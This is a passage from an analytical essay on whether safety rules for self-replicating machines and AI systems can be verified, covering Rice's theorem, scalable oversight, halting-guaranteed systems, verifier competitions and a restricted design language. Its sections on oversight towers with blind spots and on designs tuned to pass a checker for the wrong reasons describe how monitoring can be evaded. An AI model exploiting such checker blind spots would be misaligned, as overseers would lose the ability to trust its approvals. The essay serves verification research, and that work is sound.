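Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee, and that no catastrophe has followed. Engineers routinely ignore failures that would take an extraordinary coincidence. People who hold the pessimistic view think this would be a mistake here, because the builder chooses which designs reach the inspector, rather than picking them at random. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of impossibility theorems, therefore treat safety as a matter of worst-case guarantees, as in a game against an ideal adversary.

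Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs written to refer to themselves, and found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring only if nobody is looking for the bad cases. A checker that passes one forbidden design in a million would do very well against random submissions but badly against a builder who can test ten million variants on a copy of it.

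Keeping the checker secret gives only limited protection. Moser and colleagues point out that a builder learns something from every verdict, and more from reviewers' comments, and so can come to predict what will pass. Even if the builder intends no harm, design software that keeps whatever passes and discards the rest will tend to find designs that pass for the wrong reasons.

Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways of improving the checker. Besides their results on coin tosses and on searching a catalogue for one acceptable design, they consider a checker that remembers earlier cases and adjusts its standards. With its memory fixed as it stands at any given moment, this checker is an ordinary procedure, so some design defeats it. Some design also defeats a panel of programs that consult each other under fixed rules, because one program can simulate the whole panel. They exempt a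 checker that consults a human, because they do not count a person as a procedure that always finishes. This exemption offers the factory inspector little hope, since an institution that follows a written manual works much like a program, and nobody has shown that people can judge every design correctly.

Inspectors who rely on trials are especially easy to fool. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a construction that carries over directly to factories. Suppose the inspector tests orders 0 to t in year t. Each year the company submits a new version that fills those orders correctly but builds a forbidden machine in response to any higher-numbered order. Every version passes its test even though it is forbidden. The same trick works against any inspector who tests a machine on a finite set of inputs announced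 in advance and accepts it if it responds correctly to all of them.

But this inspector ignores the design. An inspector who reads it may notice the instruction about higher order numbers, and one who can't work out what the instruction does may refuse the permit. The theorems forbid a checker that always finishes and is both sound and complete. They leave open a checker that is only sound, which refuses whatever it cannot verify. (The simplest one refuses everything.)

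A sound checker accepts no forbidden design, no matter who wrote it or how well they know the checker, so a hostile builder can at most make it refuse a permitted one. This may do little harm. For example, after a sound inspector refuses the factory that runs the inspector's own program and does the opposite, the company can remove the copy of the inspector and submit an ordinary harvester plant instead, losing only some time. The pessimists would need to show that a sound checker must also refuse most of the designs that people have good reasons to want, and the undecidability theorems do not show that.

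Several of the works that prove or use these theorems accept the point. Moser and colleagues state that only the joint requirement fails. Pérez-Acle denies that gatekeeping is hopeless and proposes a checkable list that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse, with some freedom over the programs in between. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that governing AI by its behaviour fails structurally, but recommends making safety part of a system's structure and keeping behavioural checks as an extra layer.

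Others are less careful. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, we must live with a small but positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. They do not mention that every error could be the rejection of a harmless machine. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) accepts that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but cites Alfonseca and colleagues as having shown that no one can decide, while a system is running, whether an action will cause harm. The theorem they proved concerns everything a program will ever do, which is much harder to judge than its next action.

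### Machines that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues that an inspector cannot check a self-modifying machine once and rely on the result afterwards. He represents modification by a function Φ, which takes the text of a program and returns that of its next version. For a factory, Φ could return the design of the factory it builds next. The question is whether Φ preserves a program's status, so that a program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe.

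He proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether a modification preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof assumes that what the new version computes depends only on what the old version computed, that the modification makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers is unsafe and remains so. Preserving status is then a property that depends only on what a program computes. The program that never answers has this property and the program that becomes unsafe lacks it, so by Rice's theorem the property is undecidable. Under the level rule, the idle machine is compliant, contrary to his last assumption, but the proof also works if a program that never answers starts safe and stays safe.

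Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that, even for a program already known to be safe, no procedure can determine whether its next version will be safe. This does not follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes all its answers except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is right about the next version of every program known to be safe. The undecidable question is whether the original program is safe.

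A machine's good behavior does not always determine what its successor will do, as with the factory that builds one harvester and shuts down. This is a weaker claim than the view that inspecting designs cannot enforce the rule.

He also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. But a factory whose yearly update makes it produce one more spoon than the year before would keep changing its behaviour without ever breaking the level rule. Later in the paper he accepts that limiting a system to a fixed set of permitted modifications can avoid his theorem, though the system then loses some ability to improve itself.

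Gumbau Mezquita anticipates the objection that real machines are finite. An inspector can check a machine of a given finite size by exhaustive search. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 shows that no procedure can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure, so no procedure can confirm every safety rule that holds for machines of all finite sizes. This matters if a machine may grow without a stated limit, but a permit for one factory with a fixed maximum of parts and memory does not require an answer for all sizes.

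### Who checks the checker

Another argument starts from the fact that inspectors make mistakes. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) calls anything that checks a proof or a program a verifier, whether a mathematician, a community of mathematicians or a piece of software. A proof deserves only as much trust as its verifier, so someone must check the verifier, then whatever checked it, and so on without end. Having a verifier check itself doesn't solve the problem, because an error in it may cause it to report that it is correct. In practice the chain usually ends with a human, whom nobody knows how to verify.

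Yampolskiy supports this view with estimated error rates. By one estimate, at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and estimates for software range from about 2 to 50 errors per thousand lines. He concludes that complete certainty is impossible even in theory, and that AI in particular is unverifiable because an AI can serve as a verifier.

The regress is real, but it applies equally to a spoon factory, a bridge and the proof of the halting theorem, so it gives no special reason to distrust the inspection of capable machines. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe unverifiability as a corollary of Rice's theorem, but the regress would exist even if every question were decidable, because a checker can make a mistake in a calculation that is certain to finish. Yampolskiy grants that probabilistic methods can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". In their survey,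 he and Brcic rule out 100% guarantees but accept that probabilistic ones are attainable.

Gumbau Mezquita tries to prove the regress as a theorem. He considers a tower of AI systems in which each supervises the one below. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system below it will have a blind spot, where that system can misbehave undetected. A supervisor strong enough to have no blind spot must be as general as the system it watches, so his result on self-modification applies to the supervisor too. He concludes that every finite tower has an unchecked supervisor at the top. He applies this to proposals for scalable oversight, in which people or weaker systems oversee stronger ones, for example by having AI systems debate each other.

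The argument depends on his definition of a weak supervisor as one that sees only how the system behaves on a fixed set of inputs. Such a supervisor cannot read the system's program or examine a proof about it. Someone who can read the program can sometimes learn from a few lines how the system behaves on infinitely many inputs. For example, if a control program ignores its input, makes one spoon and stops, a reader can tell that it will do so for every input without testing them all.

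The theorem about towers also assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself in ways that can spoil its work. People who wanted a reliable supervisor could leave it unchanged. Even for supervisors that do change, the theorem shows only that no procedure gives the right answer about all of them. As with the Goldbach factory, that does not make any particular one impossible to verify.

### Many approvals in a row

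A long lineage of machines needs a new approval for every generation, so assurance that may be enough for a single decision can be too weak for the whole series, even if, as Yampolskiy holds, we can raise it by putting more resources into checking. If each approval independently has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in a thousand approvals is about 63%. To keep the total risk low forever, the inspector has to keep reducing the risk of each approval. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, finds a similar limit for checkers that use a statistical classifier to separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Over an endless series of updates, they cannot both keep the total risk bounded and go on approving good updates.

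Moser and colleagues show that a series of approvals can go wrong even when the checker makes no measurement errors. Their construction uses programs that attempt a set of tasks under a time limit. In a factory version, the factory receives ten kinds of order. The inspector gives it one day to fill each kind, counts the successes, and approves an updated factory whenever the count goes up. The true score is the number of kinds the factory would fill given enough time.

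| Update | Filled within a day | Filled later | Never filled | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update takes two kinds of order that the factory fills slowly, then speeds up one and abandons the other. The inspector's score rises steadily from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. Nobody has cheated, and no factory contains a copy of the inspector. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost orders. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the builder adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

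The decline happens because the inspector measures speed but cares about something else. If each approval required a proof that the true score had not fallen, the score could not fall over a thousand approvals. Likewise, a sound checker for the level rule adds no new chance of a forbidden machine with each generation, so the risk does not accumulate. The checker could still contain a programming error, as Yampolskiy would point out, and a builder who found it could exploit it repeatedly. But people can look for that error before the first approval, and correcting it once protects every later approval.

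## The view that the theorem says little about real machines

One can accept every proof so far and still think the theorem matters little to inspectors. It may not apply to the qualities people care about in a machine. It may also matter little in practice, because real machines are finite or because most designs look nothing like the ones in the proofs.

### Traits that Rice's theorem does not cover

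In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if it depends only on the function a machine computes, and these are the functional properties that Rice's theorem covers. All other traits are syntactic, and an inspector can decide some of them, such as having twelve internal states, by counting.

Fox argues that the traits we want from intelligent machines are mostly syntactic. Useless loops can slow any program down without changing its function, so a trait that requires answers within some time limit cannot be semantic. He conjectures that intelligence is such a trait, because a ChatGPT that took a year over every reply would hardly seem intelligent. He thinks morality is another, because a self-driving bus heading for a cliff may have less than a second to choose what to hit. Containment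 is also syntactic, because a machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then compute something harmless. Anyone watching its memory could read the secret, although the output never contains it. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to apply Rice's theorem to intelligence and containment, and that nobody has shown these traits to be undecidable.

He is right about Rice's theorem, which doesn't cover the level rule either. But a syntactic trait can be undecidable, as Fox accepts. One example is the trait of having an even number of lines and eventually stopping. It is syntactic because adding a blank line removes it. Yet anyone who could decide it could also decide the halting problem, by first adding a blank line to every program with an odd number of lines.

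Time limits don't make a trait decidable either. Pérez-Acle describes programs that answer every input, yet no procedure can judge them all. In a factory version, the controller responds to order number n by running some program P for n steps. The factory then makes a harvester if P is still running, or a copy of itself if P has stopped. Every order takes a predictable time, so the factory meets the kind of time limit Fox has in mind, but it complies with the level rule only if P never stops.

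Pérez-Acle's theorem on observable behaviour answers Fox for any rule about what a machine visibly does, such as building, publishing or replying. It does not cover the machine that writes down a secret and erases it, because the theorem's observer sees neither internal steps nor the clock. But a similar construction works for that case. Suppose a machine runs P in a code in which the secret cannot appear, and writes the secret on its tape if P stops. Unless running P in this code already counts as a leak, the machine is contained exactly when P never stops. A similar construction also works for rules about the clock. A factory that must ship every order within a day could run one step of P between orders, and miss every deadline once P has stopped.

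A proof exists for the level rule, but Fox is still right that each trait needs its own proof, and that nobody can prove anything about intelligence or morality until someone defines them precisely.

Fox also defends the assumption that no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. As far as present physics goes, quantum computers can simulate any physical system, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. If the assumption is correct, exotic hardware might make an inspector faster, but it would not get around the theorem.

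### Machines built to stop

The theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real factory has. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose that engineers build AI systems that are certain to stop. They suppose that people have already written a "judge", a program that determines from an input and the system's output whether the output is acceptable. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its outputs will satisfy the judge on every input. But an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed length. If the input has L bits, a verifier can in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs.

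This guarantee is easy to lose. A language model stops after at most a fixed number of words, but agent software may call it in an endless loop. A factory's controller can likewise finish every cycle and always start another. A lineage of machines can go on forever even if each machine shuts down after building the next. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that covers the whole system and forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

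They also suggest giving the system a goal of the form R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any reward. This is weaker than a counter because it makes the system stop only if the system pursues that goal, and Melo and colleagues started with the question of whether a system does what its designers specified.

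Counters would make the level rule decidable if every machine in the lineage had one and the owner fixed all orders and materials in advance. The inspector could simulate the factory until it stopped, list its products, refuse the design if any product's level was too high, and then do the same for each product. Levels fall with each generation, so this process must end. The inspector would also have to check that the products have counters, since one harvester without a counter could calculate for ever.

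Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of stopping makes a system possible to check but doesn't make it safe. However, they go too far in claiming that it also makes the system's other nontrivial properties decidable. The factory with numbered orders finishes every order, yet what it will eventually build remains undecidable because there are infinitely many orders to consider. Inputs need a limit too, and even then the number of cases grows quickly. If a factory receives one bit of sensor data a day, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input histories after a hundred days.

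### The cost of a time limit

If the permit covers only the first T steps of the control program and the inputs are fixed, the inspector can simulate those steps and see whether the factory builds a forbidden machine. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can reach the same verdict much sooner for every design by reading the design instead.

The proof reuses the factory that runs the checker on its own design and then does the opposite, this time with the limit T written into its control program. A verdict that leaves the factory time to act is therefore wrong. A checker that is always right must be so slow that the factory uses up its T steps before it can act on the verdict. If the factory needs at most c of its own steps to carry out one step of the checker, and k steps for everything else, then

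c × (the checker's steps) + k ≥ T,

so the checker takes at least (T − k)/c steps on this design. The constant c depends on the checker and on the kind of computer, but not on T, while k grows only with the number of digits in T. (The argument adapts the proof of the time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.)

The factory's design is short because doubling T adds only one binary digit to it, so an inspector can't estimate the work from the design's length. In the worst case, reading a design is at most a constant factor quicker than running it in a sandbox.

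But running the program may be practical. The theorem is about the number of steps, not the time they take, and the inspector may have a faster computer than the factory. A thirty-year permit for a controller that takes a million steps a second covers about 10¹⁵ steps. A computer that simulates a billion steps a second would need eleven days. For a slow controller with known inputs and few descendants, this view is right, and the inspector should run the program. Running time becomes a problem when the controller is as fast as the inspector's computer, when there are thousands of descendants to follow, or when the inspector has to consider many possible inputs.

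### A hundred bits of memory

If the permit has no time limit but the machine has a fixed memory, the question is still decidable. A machine with m bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program, can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it gets no input from outside, it must return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps, and from then on it repeats the same loop forever. So if it has built nothing forbidden after 2ᵐ steps, the inspector can accept it. The table shows how long the inspector may have to wait if the machine runs a billion steps a second.

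| Memory | Possible states | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A hundred bits can store about a dozen letters, and 40 trillion years is nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. Melo and colleagues recommend limits of around 2⁸⁰ steps, rather than, say, 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, to keep checking tractable. Even 2⁸⁰ steps would take a billion such computers two weeks.

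An inspector can sometimes tell what a machine will build without running it to the end. A factory that counts from zero to 2¹⁰⁰ and then copies itself would take too long to simulate, but anyone who reads its program can see that it will copy itself. The question is whether some method could make such predictions for every small machine.

Pérez-Acle applies the budget theorem with T = 2ᵐ and concludes that a checker that is always right must spend on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some design whose text is about m bits long. This is correct, but it doesn't quite settle the question about small machines. The factory in that design has to run the checker, so it may need much more than m bits of memory. The theorem shows that predicting 2¹⁰⁰ steps of activity can take about that many steps. It doesn't rule out a checker with a large memory that judges every machine with 100 bits of memory in fewer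 steps.

His result about memory does concern small machines. Suppose a checker uses s bits of memory and judges every machine with up to m bits correctly. The machine that runs the checker on its own design and does the opposite needs s bits plus some overhead. If that total were no more than m, the checker would have to judge this machine, and would get it wrong. So s must be greater than m minus the overhead. In other words, a checker working alone needs about as much memory as the largest machines it judges. (In interactive proofs, a weak checker can get around such limits by questioning a stronger helper.)

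An inspector can easily meet this requirement. The overhead can be as large as some multiple of the length of the checker's own program, so the bound guarantees nothing for 100-bit machines. For a controller with a gigabyte of memory, it means that the inspector needs roughly a gigabyte too. About twice the machine's memory is enough, because the inspector needs m bits to hold the machine's state and another m bits to count its steps. Melo and colleagues write that verifying a finite computer takes a much larger one, which in turn takes one larger still to verify. That isn't true of memory, although the inspector does run out of time.

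Machines that work together make this worse. An inspector could check every state of a 30-bit machine in a second, but ten of them exchanging messages form a system with 300 bits of memory, which has too many states to check. Engineers call this the state explosion problem, and a factory whose descendants cooperate would have it too.

### Random designs and hostile ones

All these bounds concern the hardest design anyone could submit, and they don't show how often hard designs occur. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs give some idea. The programs were for a simple computer with a few registers, and there were 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. One instruction represented the forbidden act. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not performed the act by then.

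Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those had their first violation early, with a median between steps 2 and 6 at every program length. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. For programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe ones, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Because unsafe programs were rare, even the 8-step test would have wrongly passed only about five in every thousand 24-instruction programs.

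These figures leave out every program whose status Pérez-Acle's methods could not settle, and those methods could easily fail to settle a program that violates the rule very late. Random programs are also a poor model of honest designs. Real controllers contain calendars and maintenance schedules, and a routine meant for the tenth year will first run in the tenth year, whether or not anyone intends to deceive the inspector. I expect violations to come much later in real designs than in random ones, and even among the random programs, the late violations came later as the programs grew longer.

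Longer tests also don't eliminate every kind of error. Pérez-Acle's second test checked the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. It ran each program with two different secrets and compared the published outputs after a fixed number of steps. At every test length from 64 to 4,096 steps, it wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. At the two longest settings he examined closely, all the wrongly refused programs published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

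A builder who wants to deceive the inspector can delay a violation for as long as they like. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden act at step 2d + 3, so it passes any test of up to 2d + 2 steps. Adding a digit to d makes the delay about ten times as long.

He also tested the argument behind the budget theorem by running eight checkers on programs written to contradict them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole period was right every time, while the seven faster ones were always wrong. Two of the seven simulated only part of the period, and the others searched the text for the forbidden instruction, always accepted, always refused, tossed a coin, or judged by the program's length.

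The errors were not equally serious, however. The checker that always refused and the one that searched the text each made a harmless mistake, refusing a program that then did nothing. The text search refused its program because the hostile program has to contain the forbidden instruction. The checkers that stopped simulating early accepted programs that went on to break the rule. If the aim is to keep forbidden machines out, the crude checkers that refused too much did better here than the more sophisticated ones that relied on a partial simulation.

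### Tools that can answer "unknown"

Software engineers have worked with undecidable questions for decades, and their tools succeed largely because they don't have to produce an answer in every case. A model checker searches a finite model of a system for a forbidden state that the system can reach, often using formulas that describe huge numbers of states at once. A program analyser usually replaces exact values with rougher descriptions, such as "a number from 0 to 3", and computes how each instruction changes them.

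Suppose the factory's controller calculates the level of its next product in some complicated way. If the analyser finds that the result is always between 0 and 3, it has established, without running any orders, that all the products are below the factory's own level of 5. It would then have to examine the products' programs. If the range is 0 to 7, the analyser can't determine whether a 5, 6 or 7 ever occurs, so it can try a finer description or answer "unknown". For the factory that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the analyser could easily establish that the number under examination is always even and at least 4, but it would have no way to establish that the search for two primes always succeeds.

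Pérez-Acle shows that a tool that judges designs by rough descriptions can be exact only if no description fits both a permitted design and a forbidden one. If that were so, and a computer could always find a design's description and look up the right verdict for it, the rule would be decidable. So for an undecidable rule, some descriptions must fit designs of both kinds, and for those the tool must abstain or risk an error. He reports that in a separate run on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, methods that could abstain settled 98.2% of the cases for the rule about the forbidden act and were never wrong.

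For programs that people actually write, the best evidence comes from an annual competition. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe how the latest one tested 61 tools on 36,402 tasks with programs in the language C. One kind of task asks whether a program can ever call a particular function. If that function is "build a forbidden machine", this is the factory inspector's question. The results published by SV-COMP (2026) vary enormously:

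| Type of task | Number of tasks | Best score | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, in the largest set of test programs | 3,271 | 4,709 | 4,709 |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | 11,049 | 13,281 |
| Reaching a given function, in programs derived from hardware | 1,224 | 450 | 1,951 |

A tool earns two points for correctly finding that a program complies, one for correctly finding a violation, and none for "unknown". It loses many points for a wrong verdict, and one tool scored minus 131,447 in the main group of tasks on whether a program can reach a given function. Tools designed to avoid wrong verdicts therefore answer "unknown" when the result is uncertain.

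All three questions are undecidable for programs with unlimited memory, so undecidability can't explain the differences between these rows. A tool's success depends much more on the kind of program it analyses. This supports the view that the theorem is a poor guide to ordinary cases, though the hardware row shows that ordinary cases can be hard too.

The competition is easier for the checkers than a licensing system would be. Beyer and Strejček explain that the organisers first run the checkers on the tasks in a training phase, and the teams can study the results and fix their checkers before the final run. Most of the programs in the tasks were not written to fool a checker. An inspector would have to judge new designs, and the company might have practised getting designs past a copy of the checker.

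How the inspector treats "unknown" designs therefore matters. If it approves them, a hostile builder only has to write something confusing. The Linux operating system is stricter with small programs that extend its core. As Pérez-Acle notes, its checker admits only those it can prove safe, so a programmer with a harmless but confusing extension has to rewrite it in a form the checker can verify.

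## The view that designs should be written in a restricted language

A factory inspector could adopt a policy like the one for Linux extensions. The inspector would publish a restricted design language that can express only designs for which the inspector's question is answerable, and would refuse anything written in another notation without reading it. The proofs of undecidability would not apply to designs in this language, because they rely on a design built around an arbitrary program, which the language cannot express.

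### What the inspector must accept

Pérez-Acle proves exactly when such a policy can succeed. Let P be the set of permitted designs. Within it lies a smaller set O of designs that the inspector is obliged to accept, while the rest of P is optional. The inspector needs a set A of designs that will pass, such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A must contain every design the inspector has to accept and none that the inspector has to refuse. An inspector who always reaches a verdict can succeed if and only if some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the inspector may never answer some applicants, a semi-decidable set is enough. This is because the designs that a successful inspector accepts form such a set, and any procedure that decides or semi-decides such a set can serve as the inspector.

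The difficulty of the inspector's job depends on the gap between O and P. If the inspector must accept every permitted design, A has to equal P, and the level rule is as undecidable as before. If the obligatory designs all have one recognisable form, the job can be trivial. Pérez-Acle's example is the set of programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. There are infinitely many such programs, but all are harmless and the inspector can recognise them from their text. The corresponding factories make some fixed number of spoons and shut down.

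The inspector must be able to tell whether a given design has the required form, and a way to produce examples of that form isn't enough. Suppose the inspector promises to accept any design that a particular trusted design program can output. The inspector could run the program and wait for the company's design to appear, but if the program never outputs that design, the inspector may wait forever.

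### From parts lists to loop programs

The theorem leaves open which language to choose, and the candidates range from very weak to very strong. The weakest is a fixed list, such as "400 harvesters of this type, then stop". The inspector looks up the level of each item. An acyclic build plan also allows products that build things. It is a diagram with an arrow from each machine to everything it may build, and no path of arrows loops back to its starting point. A computer can use the peeling procedure for generation ranks to check that there are no such loops.

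Neither language allows a factory to respond to orders, but a finite-state controller does. It has a fixed list of states, and in each state the next order determines what the factory builds and which state follows. With 1,000 states and 20 kinds of order, there are 20,000 transitions, and a computer can follow them all to find every state the controller can reach. If none of those states involves building a forbidden machine, the factory complies regardless of the number or sequence of orders. This is practical only if the design lists its states one by one, since even a 100-bit memory has too many states to check. Such a controller also can't count beyond a fixed limit.

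Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, studied a much stronger language whose programs still always finish. A LOOP program works on whole numbers of any size, stored in registers, and has five kinds of instruction:

- X = Y copies the number in Y into X.
- X = X + 1 adds one to X.
- X = 0 sets X to zero.
- LOOP X marks the start of a block to repeat.
- END marks the end of the block.

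The number in X when a loop starts fixes how many times its block runs, even if the block changes X. For example, the program "LOOP X, X = X + 1, END" doubles X and then stops. Only a loop can send a program back to an earlier instruction, so a program without loops runs each instruction once and finishes. Adding a loop repeats a block that already finishes, and does so a fixed number of times, so every LOOP program finishes.

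LOOP programs can add, multiply, take powers, find the xth prime number and do nearly all the arithmetic anyone needs. The functions they compute are the primitive recursive functions, a class logicians already knew. *Program Structure and Computational Complexity*, a draft of Ritchie's thesis, describes the aim as restricting a language so that the form of a program is related to the complexity of its computation. In LOOP, how deeply the loops are nested gives a limit on the running time, calculated by applying a basic function once for each instruction in the program. That function is 2x for depth one and 2ˣ for depth two. For depth three it is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, which has nearly 20,000 digits when x is 5.

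Meyer and Ritchie admit that these limits are far too generous to be useful in practice. Reading the program isn't always enough to find a better limit, either. They prove that for programs with loops nested three or more deep, no procedure can always tell whether a program runs within the limits for the next lower depth.

### Endless orders

LOOP is one of many total languages, in which every program finishes on every input. If the factory receives a single order, the inspector can run the control program and see what it builds. The company can't defeat this check with a factory that runs the inspector's program on its own design and does the opposite. To do so, the company would have to write the inspector's program in LOOP, but no LOOP program can run every LOOP program. If one could, it could be used to write a LOOP program that contradicts its own output.

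But factories keep receiving orders, and a company can write the factory with numbered orders in LOOP. On order n, that factory runs a program P for n steps. It makes harvesters if P has not stopped by then and copies of itself if P has, so its compliance still depends on whether P ever stops. LOOP can express this because one step of any program is simple arithmetic on a coded description of its memory, and a loop can repeat that step n times. A language that allows only quick programs would not help, because the factory could run P for one step per digit of n instead.

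Matos (2015), in *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primitive recursive functions*, compares two questions about LOOP programs. The first is whether a program's outputs on 1 to n are all prime, where n is its output on 0. This is decidable, because the inspector needs only n + 1 runs. The second is whether the program ever outputs 0, which is the factory inspector's question if 0 stands for a forbidden machine. This is undecidable.

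Matos (2016) notes in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions, so some questions about their behaviour are decidable. Matos had conjectured that reading a LOOP program never decides anything that running it could not. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, gives a counterexample, which depends on measuring how complicated a series of outputs is.

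The complexity of a series is defined here as the length of the shortest LOOP program that begins by producing it. An inspector can calculate this by trying all LOOP programs in order of length, because they always finish. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether, for every n, the first n outputs of a LOOP program have a complexity of at most n. If the program is 500 symbols long, the complexity of its first n outputs can never exceed 500, because the program itself produces them. The inspector therefore has to check only the values of n below 500. Someone who sees the outputs without the program can never be sure that the limit always holds, because the next output may be complicated enough to break it.

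Hoyrup then proves that anything an inspector can confirm from the text of a program in a total language, the inspector could also confirm by running the program and knowing some upper limit on its length. Every confirmable property is a combination of two kinds of fact. One is that the outputs begin in a certain way, and the other is that their complexity stays within an allowance that a computer can calculate and that grows without limit. The result covers any total language whose programs a computer can list.

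Compliance with the level rule isn't such a combination. Suppose an honest factory makes a harvester for every order, and its first products and some allowance together guarantee compliance. Now suppose the factory with numbered orders uses a busy beaver as its program P. Busy beavers run for longer than any limit that a computer can calculate from their size, so with a large enough one, the allowance has grown beyond the length of this second factory's program by the time the first forbidden machine appears. The second factory passes the same test as the honest one but breaks the rule.

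### A language with numbered levels

Restricting what the controller can calculate is therefore the wrong approach for this rule. It works better to restrict how a control program can refer to the machines it builds. In the small language below, a design is a finite list of machine types, each with a name, a level and a control program. The program may calculate anything, in any ordinary programming language, and may run for ever. The language has three features that concern building:

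- A machine can build only by the instruction "build T", where T is the name of a type, written out in the program. The program can't calculate a name.
- The new machine runs the control program listed for T, and no machine can alter a control program.
- A builder may give its product data, such as a map, but nothing can turn data into build instructions.

With these features, a harvester can carry an interpreter and simulate a whole factory from a tape, but this only computes what the factory would build. To build any of it, the harvester needs build instructions in its own program. Nobody can write a universal constructor in this language, because a universal constructor has to build any machine its tape describes.

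The checking algorithm has three steps:

1. Check that the text is well formed, that no two types share a name, and that every level is a whole number from 0 upwards.
2. Go through the control programs, and at each instruction "build T" look up T. Refuse the design if T is not on the list, or if its level is not lower than that of the type whose program contains the instruction.
3. If no instruction fails, accept the design.

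The inspector runs none of the control programs, and the work takes little longer than reading the text. Here is a design that passes:

```
FACTORY, level 5
    for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
        if n is the sum of two primes, build HARVESTER
        otherwise, build DEPOT
DEPOT, level 4
    repeat for ever: build HARVESTER
HARVESTER, level 3
    repeat for ever: harvest, and build CRATE when full
CRATE, level 0
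    do nothing
```

The first four rows of the table show the checks on this design. In a second design, the company changes "build DEPOT" to "build FACTORY", which turns it into the Goldbach factory described earlier. The last row shows the instruction that fails.

| Builder | Instruction | Levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTORY | build HARVESTER | 3 is lower than 5 | pass |
| FACTORY | build DEPOT | 4 is lower than 5 | pass |
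| DEPOT | build HARVESTER | 3 is lower than 4 | pass |
| HARVESTER | build CRATE | 0 is lower than 3 | pass |
| FACTORY (second design) | build FACTORY | 5 is not lower than 5 | refuse |

For the first design, the inspector doesn't need to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, because the factory may build either product. The inspector refuses the second design, even though it would comply if the conjecture were true. The algorithm also refuses the factory that runs the inspector's program and does the opposite, because the text of that factory's design contains an instruction to copy itself. Once refused, that factory would make only harvesters. In both cases the inspector may reject a permitted design but doesn't approve a forbidden one.

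In an accepted design, a lineage that starts at level L contains at most L + 1 machines. The proof uses the invariant that each machine runs, unaltered, the control program listed for its type. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. This one holds for the first machine. Suppose it holds for a machine of type S. Anything that machine builds comes from an instruction "build T" in the program listed for S and runs the program listed for T, so the invariant holds for the product too. The inspector has read that instruction and checked that T has a lower level than S. Levels therefore fall with every generation, and from L they can fall at most L times before reaching 0.

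The proof holds whether or not the control programs ever stop, and whatever orders arrive. It needs only the text of the design, because the inspector checks a property of the text that implies the required behaviour. The levels are labels that the company chooses, and each label is an upper limit on the machine's generation rank. Suitable labels exist exactly when the company's diagram of build instructions has no cycle. The language is in effect the acyclic build plan with a general-purpose computer inside every machine. If the law measures levels by the number of parts, the inspector compares those numbers instead.

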